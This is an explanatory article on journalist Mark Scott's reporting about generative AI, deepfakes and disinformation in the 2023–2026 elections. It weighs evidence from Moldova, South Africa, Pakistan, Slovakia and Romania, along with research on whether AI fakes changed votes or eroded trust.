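# Mark Scott on generative AI, disinformation and elections

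## Who Mark Scott is, and how an AI fake could affect a vote

Mark Scott is a journalist and researcher who writes about technology policy, especially how large online platforms affect politics and how governments try to regulate them. Until the late summer of 2024 he was chief technology correspondent at the political news organisation POLITICO. His last months there fell in the 2023 and 2024 election cycle, when nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote, according to the misinformation researchers Simon and Altay (2025) in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. It was also the first such cycle in which almost anybody could make a convincing false recording of a politician. Scott covered AI and the elections in a series called Bots and Ballots, and judged AI disinformation to be real but "not an existential threat". His colleague Robertson (2024) was recommending the series to readers by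 May, in *The AI elections fracas is well underway*. Scott sounded more alarmed in January 2026, when he told readers in *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?* that it was "time to freak out", though he still found it hard to believe that AI would skew the outcome of any election that year.

### Career and disclosed roles

Scott was London correspondent for Bloomberg Businessweek before he moved to the New York Times, where he first reported on European finance after the 2008 crash. He later became the Times's European technology correspondent, according to Brown University's fellowship page, *Mark Scott*. After almost a decade at the Times, he moved to POLITICO, where he led technology coverage. While there, he also spent more than a year as a visiting fellow at Brown's Information Futures Lab. He used the fellowship to interview more than 50 officials, academics, campaigners and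 company executives about what data outsiders need from social media platforms and how they might get it.

On 2 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, he joined the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the part of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that studies online manipulation. The Atlantic Council's announcement said he had covered every Western election and referendum since 2016, a broad claim that comes from his employer. AI fakes are only one part of what he writes about. His brief at the lab is comparative digital regulation, including the EU's Digital Services Act. His DFRLab staff page lists an analysis of Russian interference in Moldova and a February 2025 study, written with Oliver Marsh, of X and the German election. The German study covered Elon Musk's exchanges with the leader of the far-right AfD and the attention they brought the party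 on X.

His newsletter, Digital Politics, began at about the same time as the move. It reached its hundredth edition in June 2026, after 22 months and just under 260,000 words. Scott (2026) devoted that edition, *Digital Politics at 100*, to things he had got wrong, including part of his reading of Romania's annulled presidential election. He is also a research fellow at the Hertie School's Centre for Digital Governance in Berlin, sits on the advisory board of an AI policy project at the University of Amsterdam, and is a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, a news and analysis site.

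Scott advised Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for about ten months, which bears directly on his criticism of regulators and on what he wrote about Ofcom during that time. Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires it to keep a committee that advises it on misinformation and disinformation. Ofcom (2025) appointed Scott to that committee for three years from 1 May 2025, with four other new members and a chair, Lord Allan, who had spent a decade as a policy executive at Facebook. In July 2025, in a passage about Ofcom in *The Fake News Factory*, Scott told readers that he sat on the committee and was writing in a personal capacity. His term was due to end in April 2028, but a note above *UK's Online Safety Push Pits Expectations Versus Reality* (Scott, 2026) gives February 2026 as the end of his service.

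### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The phrase became common after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Plenty of deceptive video is made without AI. In May 2019, a crudely doctored clip made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk, and it spread quickly. The Atlantic Council (2024) calls such videos "cheapfakes".

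Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people. Misinformation is the same content spread without that intent, so a fake recording posted as disinformation becomes misinformation when a voter who believes it passes it on. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often covert and sometimes run by a state, to shift opinion or behaviour. A current example is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Scott thinks foreign operations get too much of the attention. In *The Fake News Factory* he called state-backed actors "a very public sideshow" to domestic influencers, scammers, partisan media and politicians, who know their audiences better and already have their trust.

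### From a fake to a changed result

For a fake to change who wins, someone has to make it, it has to reach voters before they vote, and some of them have to believe it. Some of those people then have to switch their vote or stay home, and the margin between the candidates has to be small enough for those votes to matter.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the effect of a fake shrinks. Suppose a million people plan to vote in an election between candidates A and B, and a fake recording of A taking a bribe appears two days before the election.

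| Stage | Invented share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to vote | – | 1,000,000 |
| Hear the recording in time | 20% of those voters | 200,000 |
| Believe it | 25% of those who hear it | 50,000 |
| Had been going to vote for A | 40% of those who believe it | 20,000 |
| Stay home because of it | 3% of A's believing supporters | 600 |
| Switch to B because of it | 2% of A's believing supporters | 400 |

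A's lead shrinks by one vote for each supporter who stays home and by two for each who switches, because B gains the vote she loses. The fake therefore reduces her lead by 600 + (2 × 400), or 1,400 votes. If she would otherwise have won by 1,000 votes, she now loses. If she would have won by 10,000, a single percentage point, she still wins comfortably, even though 200,000 people heard the recording.

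Because the shares are multiplied together, the result is also sensitive to changes in them. If the proportions who hear the recording, believe it and act on it all double, the damage grows eightfold, to 11,200 votes, which overturns the one-point lead as well. The result therefore depends a good deal on which numbers are realistic, and the evidence is much better for some stages than for others.

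Making a fake is no longer much of an obstacle. Scott wrote in July 2025 that the cost of generating this material was "almost zero", and nobody in the debate seriously disputes that the cost is falling.

The reach of such fakes is harder to judge. Scott cites a count by Reset Tech, an advocacy group, of more than 150 YouTube channels that attacked the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, with AI-generated fakery in 2025. They put out roughly 56,000 videos, which drew almost 1.2 billion views, or about 21,000 per video. These figures don't show how many voters the videos reached, because one person can account for hundreds of views and many viewers may live outside Britain. Much also depends on the recommender system, the algorithm a platform uses to choose which posts each user sees. Scott called these systems a black box and said that his own account rested on his research, anecdote and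 conversations with policymakers and executives.

Chatbots can now also spread a fake video's claims to voters who never saw the video. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

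Whether people believe a fake depends less on its technical quality than one might expect. The Pelosi clip was crude but spread anyway, perhaps because people use such material to repeat what they already think. If that is right, most people who believe a fake about A were never going to vote for her, which is why the table has a line for this. Some experts whose views the Atlantic Council collected in 2024 also expected national media to quickly debunk a synthetic video of a presidential candidate. They worried more about local races, where the newspapers that might have debunked a fake are short of money or gone.

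People who believe a fake must then act on it, and decades of research on campaigning suggest that few would. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 review by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found that the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. A later experiment aimed eight months of online advertising at two million persuadable voters and found only slight effects on turnout. The comparison is imperfect because these experiments measured ordinary campaigning, which voters expect and discount, rather than a fabricated scandal on the eve of a vote. Still, anyone who assumes that a fifth or a tenth of believers will change their vote needs a reason to think that fakes work far better than ordinary campaigning.

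A fake may have a better chance of affecting a vote if it keeps people at home, since that does not require changing anyone's opinion of a candidate. During Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn and that the election was off, and it urged her supporters not to vote. Connolly won, but Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the UK's Electoral Commission, still said that a similar video in a British election "will move a significant amount of votes" (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Connolly's victory neither supports nor refutes his forecast, since she could have lost votes to the deepfake and still won.

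A case in Slovakia in 2023 did the most to make the whole sequence look plausible. Two days before the parliamentary election, a recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to tell a well-known journalist about a plan to buy votes from the Roma minority. His party had been polling neck and neck with former prime minister Robert Fico's, according to Biddle in *How AI is supercharging political disinformation ops*. There was little time for a correction, and the polls suggested that a small shift in votes could change the result. But we can't tell from the timing or the polls how many Slovaks believed the recording or acted on it.

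### Changing a result and lowering trust

Some researchers would say that this sequence focuses on the wrong effect. According to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Russia's influence operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely what they believe. A team at Clemson University traced Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelenskyy from social media into Google searches. People who look up a rumour may not believe it, but it has still taken up some of their attention.

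Scott's worry in 2026 is different again, and concerns the volume of AI content. If tricksters or rival campaigns can flood social media with convincing fakes, while honest campaigns use the same tools for their ordinary material, he thinks some voters will begin to doubt everything they see, including real footage. He does not expect a single piece of AI "slop", his word for cheap mass-produced AI content, to change many votes, because people consider many things when they choose a candidate.

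This kind of harm can occur without a close race, and even if nobody is fooled. A voter who correctly spots ten fakes may trust the next video less, even though it is genuine. This loss of trust is also much harder to measure than a changed result, which can at least be assessed from votes and margins. The Reset Tech figures that Scott offers count videos and views, but don't show whether viewers became more suspicious. Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI and elections could also reduce people's trust in democracy.

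### What people feared before 2024

Most of the predictions made in 2023 were about election results, but not all were about fakes. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether organisations could use language models to get voters to behave in particular ways, and Altman said he was concerned about it. The Harvard professors Fung and Lessig (2023) took up that question in a widely reprinted essay, *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*. They warned of a machine that tailors its persuasion to each voter and need not forge anything.

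Katie Harbath, who led Facebook's election work from 2013 to 2019, expected 2024 to be "exponentially more challenging" than 2016 or 2020. She said in Axios' *Democracy isn't ready for its AI test* (2023) that election plans needed 18 to 24 months of work, but the American primaries were then only seven months away. In *Harvard's cybersecurity guru warns that AI is 'uniquely suited to internet-era propaganda'*, the security expert Schneier (2023) discussed Russia, China and Iran, and saw AI as the next stage of the foreign interference that had entered a new era in 2016.

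The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2023) in December that voters could see last-minute fakes of President Biden "being rushed to a hospital", a run on the banks, or bombings. Fakes about events could affect a vote without changing what people think of the candidates. For example, a false report of violence near polling stations could keep voters at home.

The most dramatic warning came from Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. In September 2023 she said in Washington that the world was facing a "tech-enabled Armageddon", which generative AI had made worse, and that it would know by the end of 2024 whether democracy "lives or dies". Simon and Altay quote her words as an example of the early alarm and credit them to "Scott, 2023". Their reference list shows that this is L. Scott, a Voice of America reporter, not Mark Scott, and the VOA report attributes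 the words to Ressa.

Specialists shared much of the worry. Simon and Altay cite a survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which 86 percent expressed significant or extreme concern that AI would help spread falsehoods, and 79 percent expressed the same level of concern about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But in 2023, before the elections that would test the claim, Simon, Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. There is no known forecast by Mark Scott from that year, though he later said that the stories he wrote in 2024 "asked everyone to calm down".

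## What Scott reported during the 2024 campaigns

Scott's main reporting on the 2024 campaigns was Bots and Ballots, which POLITICO finished publishing in May 2024, almost six months before the American election. He spoke to election officials, campaigners and people who sell AI tools, and he and his colleague Hanne Cokelaere analysed AI companies' public statements. The cases he reported differ a good deal in how much AI contributed to the problems. His report from Moldova is the most detailed.

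### Moldova and the rose hips

Moldova lies between Romania and Ukraine. Its president, Maia Sandu, wants it to join the EU, while Russia keeps troops in the breakaway region of Transnistria. Just before New Year 2024, grainy, fake footage on the messaging app Telegram appeared to show Sandu banning people from gathering rose hips, supposedly to protect the environment. The footage soon spread on Facebook, according to Moldova Live's *Moldova struggles to break free from the grip of Russia's AI-fueled disinformation*, which retells Scott's report. Sandu denied the ban in a New Year message on Facebook.

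Moldovans make a traditional winter drink from rose hips, which are free to pick. The average income is barely more than $1,000 a month, and many people remember relatives foraging for food in the forests in Soviet times, so a ban would have looked like a well-off president taking something free from the poor. It also fit the views of critics who already called Sandu a Western puppet and thought she would give up national customs to join the EU. The claim was probably also easier to believe because it was small, since governments do announce petty environmental rules and few people would think to check one.

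Moldovan reports from the time raise some doubt about how much of this was due to AI. In the message quoted in Rusica's *Maia Sandu*, Sandu said people in the villages had told her about the rose-hip ban, which she called the latest lie. Rusica describes the new deepfake separately, as a mock New Year greeting in which an actress playing Sandu asks for votes. In Balkan Insight's *Moldova Dismisses Deepfake Video Targeting President Sandu* (2023), the fake president speaks ironically about her citizens' standard of living. Neither account mentions the ban as part of the video. It may have been one line in the video, or it may have been a village rumour, spread largely by word of mouth, that later became attached to it.

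A deepfake from the previous month is better documented. Its makers filmed a woman dressed in black, replaced her face and voice with Sandu's, and presented the result as a news item from the public broadcaster. A Facebook page paid between €2,000 and €2,500 to run it as an advertisement, and more than a million Facebook and Instagram users saw it, according to Radio Moldova's *A new deepfake with Maia Sandu on social networks*. The same page bought advertising for Ilan Shor, a fugitive oligarch whom a Moldovan court had sentenced to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering. Moldovan authorities say he works under Moscow's direction.

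Sandu's national security adviser, Stanislav Secrieru, told Scott that the deepfakes were a new phase of Russia's "hybrid warfare", or attacks by methods short of open war. Much of Scott's report covered the other methods. While POLITICO was in the country, hackers attacked government websites for 36 hours. Alexandru Coretchi, who runs the state's cybersecurity service, thought they were retaliating for the seizure that April of about €1 million from pro-Russian politicians. The politicians were returning from Moscow, where they had been planning for the October votes. These explanations come from officials in Sandu's administration, who had an interest in blaming Russia, but international observers later described a similar mix of money and disinformation.

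### Moldova's votes in 2024 and 2025

On 20 October 2024, Moldovans voted for a president and on whether to write the goal of EU membership into the constitution. Observers from ODIHR, part of the intergovernmental security organisation OSCE, found in *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025) that officials ran the voting well, but that people had offered voters illicit money and active disinformation had marred the campaign. Moldovan authorities and others told them that this interference came mainly from Russia and pro-Russian forces. The report's executive summary does not mention deepfakes. It criticises Sandu's side for misusing state resources and finds that media coverage favoured her. A second mission, from the International Republican Institute, called the interference unprecedented and put vote buying first, according to Moldpres' *IRI observation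 mission says elections in Moldova held with unprecedented interferences*.

The referendum passed with 50.4 percent, so even a small influence on either side could have changed the result. Buying votes is a much more direct way to change a result than faking a video, because it works without convincing the voter of anything. Sandu won a second term in the run-off on 3 November.

Money was prominent again before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. More than 130,000 Moldovans had received payments for anti-EU activities through an app called Taito, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's briefing *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*. That equals about 4 percent of the 3.3 million registered voters, though a payment does not prove a changed vote. In August, Shor publicly offered protesters up to $3,000 a month. There were also deepfakes, including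 one in July of a former head of the election commission making false statements about foreign interference.

*Paid to post* (DFRLab, 2025) describes an undercover investigation by the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă into an operation with ties to Moscow that was reportedly paying people to run fake accounts and spread falsehoods. In the last days before the vote, false corruption claims from Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that had also invented stories about Zelenskyy, drew 17 million views on X, several times Moldova's population, according to *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025). AP reported that an outlet with technical links to Russia was paying "engagement farms" in Africa to promote its stories on X, which can make a campaign's audience look much bigger than it is. Sandu's party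 kept its majority in parliament.

### South Africa, Pakistan and Latin America

Janet Love, vice-chair of South Africa's Electoral Commission, told Scott before the election of 29 May 2024 that her colleagues felt "a huge need for greater capacity and expertise" and constantly noticed the gap between having the right measures and being able to carry them out.

The wave of AI fakes that worried her commission turned out to be small. DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024), published about a month before Scott joined the lab, found few AI fakes compared with older kinds of falsehood and no evidence that they affected the result. In one fake, President Biden threatened sanctions if the ruling African National Congress (ANC) won. In another, Donald Trump urged South Africans to vote for the MK party of former president Jacob Zuma. Zuma's daughter shared the Trump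 video with laughing emojis, and it drew more than 150,000 views. Two other users replied with Trump fakes they had made with a free tool, each endorsing a different party.

Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, had expected to face a very large number of deepfakes. In Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), Kirsten Cosser describes clips so poorly made that some still carried the watermark of the tool that made them. Most of the falsehoods she and her colleagues dealt with were real pictures with false captions, invented documents and baseless claims of vote rigging. Her simplest explanation was that South Africa's false-information business was already succeeding without AI.

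Those older methods had serious consequences. The MK party went to court over false claims of "missing" votes, according to *Safeguarding Democracy* (2025), a set of case studies from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections. Rumours of tampering also put off people the commission needed as temporary election staff. Love later gave the example of a woman in KwaZulu-Natal who was forced out of her home at three in the morning.

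Love was right about capacity, then, even though AI was a small part of what her commission had to handle. She told Heard in *The IEC's multifaceted shield against the AI disinformation hurricane* that she expected the November 2026 local elections to be like "disinformation on steroids" compared with 2024. Local contests often have thin margins, and false stories can spread through neighbourhood WhatsApp groups without officials noticing. The commission was recruiting social media staff, but a May 2026 interview with Victor Shale, one of its deputy chief executives, was still headlined *'We're always behind'* (Heard, 2026).

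Pakistan's best-known example was a speech in the cloned voice of Imran Khan, the former prime minister, who was in prison during the campaign for the February 2024 election. Khan sent out a script in shorthand, his party rewrote it in his usual speaking style, and ElevenLabs software read it in the cloned voice. The four-minute speech was part of a five-hour online rally that reportedly reached more than 4.5 million viewers, according to The Decoder's *AI steps in as Imran Khan's voice for a virtual rally*. After the election, the cloned voice also gave a victory speech, which Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, called one of the wildest recent stories in world politics. Khan never spoke the words, but this was not disinformation, because he had supplied the message and wanted people to hear it. The labelling is more doubtful, because International IDEA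 found that his party did not always tell people when it was using AI.

Robertson, summarising the series, wrote that Khan had caused a political earthquake "largely driven" by his use of generative AI. Candidates aligned with Khan won more seats than any other group, though rival parties formed the government. But it is hard to establish that AI was the main cause, because Khan was already a national celebrity and his party had a large network of volunteers who pushed its messages across platforms. International IDEA thinks AI and social media were key to the party's success, but notes that language models handled Urdu poorly, which made their output less credible. People also used AI against the party, circulating fakes the day before the vote that claimed some of its candidates had stepped down. The Connolly deepfake made a similar claim in Ireland the following year.

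The evidence from Latin America is thinner. An Argentine analyst told Scott that her team had seen a cascade of AI-assisted falsehoods about the region's elections, especially audio, but Robertson's summary gives no count. International IDEA's study of Mexico also mentions altered audio, along with fabricated intimate images, in a campaign where women faced much online abuse. Forgers have good reason to prefer audio, because it has no lips or hands to get wrong and people expect a secret recording to sound bad.

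### Campaigners, sellers and a detection tool

Scott also looked for people who wanted to use the technology well. Hannah O'Rourke, a co-founder of the London nonprofit Campaign Lab, told him that there were "interesting, creative AI solutions" that could help people campaign better, and she wanted to work out how to use them in ways she thought were right. Few people understand both AI and elections, so campaigners struggle to tell good tools from bad ones. Indonesian parties had this problem in 2024 with chatbots that answered voters' questions in the candidates' voices. International IDEA reports that the bots gave incorrect and misleading answers.

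There was also little money in selling AI services for elections. A Lithuanian entrepreneur who ran an AI marketing company told Scott that nobody had taken up its election services. This is weak evidence about demand for fakes, because a registered company mostly hears from customers who are willing to be seen buying. Someone planning a forgery can use a free tool instead, as the South Africans who made the rival Trump fakes did.

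Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist who had warned in 2023 about fakes of a hospitalised Biden, had built a tool to detect deepfakes. He told Scott that it was by design "a money-losing proposition" and would remain one. This is more worrying than the Lithuanian firm's lack of customers. Making a fake costs almost nothing, but if checking for fakes always loses money, donors, governments or the platforms have to fund it. An election commission like Love's, which was already short of staff, would have trouble finding the money.

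### Scott's verdict

In the column that closed the series, Scott wrote that AI-fuelled disinformation was "upon us" but "not an existential threat". He wanted readers to consider it alongside "old-school" campaign tactics and the hacking and foreign meddling that some elections also face. He advised them to stay vigilant during that year's elections but not to fall for the hype.

His own cases support this fairly well. In Moldova, the fakes were used alongside hacking and cash. Khan used AI to deliver what were otherwise ordinary campaign speeches. But the column appeared in May, before South Africa and Mexico had voted and months before Moldova and the United States did, so it was partly a forecast. By October, the Atlantic Council was reporting that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. It also cited Microsoft's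 finding that many groups running influence operations had gone back to simpler manipulations that had worked before.

AI can still do harm even if it belongs in the same category as older methods. International IDEA concluded from Pakistan's experience that generative AI can "supercharge" existing influence campaigns. If AI makes fake accounts and forged recordings cheaper to produce, it will add to familiar problems, and counting deepfakes will miss most of its effect.

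### "Post-post-truth"

In the same column, Scott was much more pessimistic about the future. He believed the world was heading for a "post-post-truth" era, in which "people will think everything, and I mean everything, is made up". This would take the "fake news" complaint to its extreme, with people distrusting even the most authentic-looking material. In such a world, he wrote, "it's only rational to not have faith in anything". He added that "we're not there yet", but Robertson's summary goes further and says that developing and middle-income countries were already there.

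The prediction and the verdict can both be true, because the verdict is about whether fakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, while the prediction is about what years of fakes might do to people's trust. DFRLab reached similar conclusions about South Africa. It found no effect on the result but expected growing use of AI to make voters more cynical, perhaps until they mistrusted everything. DFRLab did not measure this effect on voters.

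General distrust would even make individual fakes less dangerous, but it would also lead voters to reject much more true information. Suppose a voter sees 100 genuine clips and 10 fakes during a campaign, and believes 80 of the genuine ones and 4 of the fakes. If growing suspicion halves both numbers, she will be fooled by two fewer fakes but will also disbelieve 40 more genuine clips. Distrust also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss a real recording as AI, a danger that Cosser thought had received too little attention.

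The word "existential" makes the two positions harder to reconcile. Voters who believe nothing can't use evidence to judge a government, so an election would lose much of its purpose. That would be a more serious threat to democracy than any single deepfake. Scott's reassurance therefore holds only for that year's elections, which is how he limited it.

Scott's advice has a related problem. He left much of the work to voters, advising them to bring out their inner sceptic. This helps if they check particular claims against sources that have earned some trust, but if they only become more suspicious, they move closer to the condition he feared. Simon and Altay worry that alarm about AI can itself damage trust, and their concern applies to warnings like his too.

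It is also unclear how much of the distrust comes from AI. International IDEA describes high levels of disbelief in genuine political information in Pakistan, but the research it cites dates from 2022, before generative AI was in wide use. A sociologist quoted by IWPR said one of the most widespread stories in Transnistria was that Moldova's elections were not free or fair, a claim that can be made without a deepfake. DFRLab traced one of South Africa's most persistent rumours in 2024, that officials would count an unused vote for the ANC, back to at least 2011. When Africa Check debunked the rumour on TikTok in a video with an AI-generated presenter, one user asked how anybody could know that Africa Check was genuine.

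## Whether AI changed election results

When Scott called AI disinformation "not an existential threat" in May 2024, Britain, France and the United States had yet to vote. By the end of the year researchers had enough cases to test his claim, and the main studies found no sign that AI fakes had changed a national result. But none of those researchers could observe whether AI fakes had changed anyone's vote. They counted fakes, tracked who shared them, or reasoned from what political scientists already knew about persuasion.

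### How many fakes went viral

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, followed the campaigns as they happened. Its first report, in May 2024, found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That summer CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

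Most of the British fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024). CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories and often left its prompts in the published text. Few people engaged with the articles, although Russian media influencers passed some on to tens of thousands of users.

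CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). The law firm's summary gives no total. CETaS also commissioned data on how three of the best-known deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Its ten biggest spreaders included three news organisations and a fact-checker, all four reporting that it was fake. A fake's view count can therefore include many people who saw it together with the correction.

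Sam Stockwell, who led the CETaS research, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. Stockwell gave two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*: AI fakes were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people consuming them often agreed with them already. The tracking data only partly support the second reason, because they cover accounts that shared a fake, not undecided voters who may have watched one without reposting it. Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48 percent of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. But people are poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who enjoyed a fake about a candidate they already disliked could honestly have answered yes.

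### What the fakes were for

Counting fakes doesn't show whether AI was needed to make them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined that question in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's tracker of AI use in the 2024 elections, judged whether the maker meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

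Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. For the other 39, a photo editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One supposed AI video actually featured a hired stage actor. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cheap fakes, made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election.

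Their best-known example is the robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and American regulators fined the man responsible $6 million under existing rules against such calls.

The cost argument is stronger for a single fake than for thousands. The YouTube channels that attacked Keir Starmer in 2025 put out roughly 56,000 videos. At $200 each, making them by hand would have cost more than $11 million. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, so the extra ones mostly compete for the attention of partisans who already consume a lot of them. A bigger problem is that their sample contains only cases journalists noticed, and they accept that many may be missing. A similar list kept by the German Marshall Fund had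 133 entries, though it began in September 2023.

### Why votes are hard to move

Simon and Altay argue that even a widely seen fake would struggle to change many votes. It has to compete for attention with everything else in a campaign, and more than $15 billion went into the 2024 American election cycle. Voters also already have party loyalties, often formed early in life. In one large experiment, researchers removed political advertising from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates. Fact-checking, perhaps a closer comparison, reliably corrects people's false beliefs but barely changes how they intend to vote, which suggests that planting a false belief may not change their vote much either.

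Much of this evidence comes from the United States, where most voters know the parties well. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, and Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument applies best where politics is polarised and the main parties are equally good at reaching voters. These arguments apply less well to an unknown candidate in a crowded field, because voters have few settled opinions about that candidate.

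Simon and Altay are also doubtful about AI-driven microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to small groups of voters. Scott seems to rate it more highly. *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2024) summarises what he said on a panel on 25 November 2024, after the American election. According to its paraphrase, he played down the fear that deepfakes would dominate and pointed to campaigns' growing use of language models to analyse voter data and target messages, which had proven highly effective for reaching specific audiences. He also warned that foreign actors had used generative AI to interfere in elections. His view of targeting and Simon and Altay's can both be right, since a message can reach its intended audience without persuading them.

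More recent research may weaken the general argument that AI can't persuade people. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes findings suggesting that AI could get voters to switch candidates, possibly with false information. These findings are a reason for caution about future elections, but they don't show that AI changed people's votes in 2024.

### Why finding no effect doesn't rule one out

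Suppose a fake lowers a candidate's share of the vote by half a percentage point. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't reliably detect the change. To distinguish a half-point change from chance, a pollster would need to question roughly 77,000 people before the fake appeared and another 77,000 afterwards. Even then, she wouldn't know whether the fake or something else that week had caused the change. Yet half a point can decide a close vote. Moldova's referendum on EU membership passed with 50.4 percent.

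A better test would compare similar voters who did and didn't see the fake, but only the platforms have data on who saw it. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, found the lack of evidence reassuring but wanted researchers to get much better access to platform data. The existing studies make a large effect in 2024 unlikely but provide little evidence about small ones. This is enough to support Scott's verdict that AI disinformation was no existential threat, since he did not claim that it had never changed a vote.

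Some harms wouldn't appear in a measure of vote switching. In Britain, people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, and Stockwell worries that this could discourage women from standing, which would affect an election before the campaign starts. Other harms came from suspicion of AI. A British candidate received online abuse after people decided he didn't exist because his profile picture looked edited, and some Americans claimed that Biden's real televised address about leaving the race was fake.

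### What the 80 percent figure counted

Myers and Thompson made the opposing case in the New York Times in 2025, reporting in *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* that AI had begun to affect election results. They wrote that AI was used in more than 80 percent of the elections in 2024 and had played a decisive role in Romania. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *‘Really scary territory’* (2025).

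The figure comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. Its researchers collected 215 incidents of generative AI use from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports incidents in 40 of those countries, or 80 percent. A country with one AI-translated speech counts as much towards that figure as one with dozens of malicious deepfakes. This helps explain why it is so much higher than CETaS's 19 elections out of 112, which were cases of interference from an earlier period.

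The study also found that generative AI played a harmful role in 69 percent of incidents, but that figure is based on media reports. It records how the incidents were portrayed and doesn't measure damage to a candidate or a result. When it released the study, IPIE (2025) acknowledged that the specific impact of generative AI on particular elections "remains difficult to measure".

Counts like this also depend on how thoroughly people search for cases. DGAP's *AI Democracy Initiative* points out that campaigns often have little reason to reveal that they use AI, so some uses never enter a database. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that there are no comprehensive figures for electoral deepfakes in 2025 because news coverage fell. A lower count for that year could therefore reflect fewer deepfakes or only less coverage of them.

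### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best candidate for one that AI changed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, was polling at about 5 percent, according to the University of Oxford. He joined no debates and campaigned almost entirely online, but won the first round in November with 22.9 percent, as the Washington Examiner's *Romania makes history overturning election due to allegations of foreign interference online* reported. On 6 December, two days before his run-off against the pro-Western Elena Lasconi, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The judges cited opaque use of digital technology and AI, as well as violations attributed to "state actors", according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*.

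The court acted after Romania declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. According to ZNetwork's *Romanians told to vote better*, an opinion piece against the annulment, the documents alleged that influencers had received €380,000 to promote Georgescu and that 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts had helped his videos go viral. Solea's *Why Romania’s election was annulled and what happens next* says the documents exposed evidence of manipulation and illegal campaign financing, along with suspected Russian interference. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* is more sceptical, and points out that the documents described Russia's methods but contained no evidence of the Russian operation at work.

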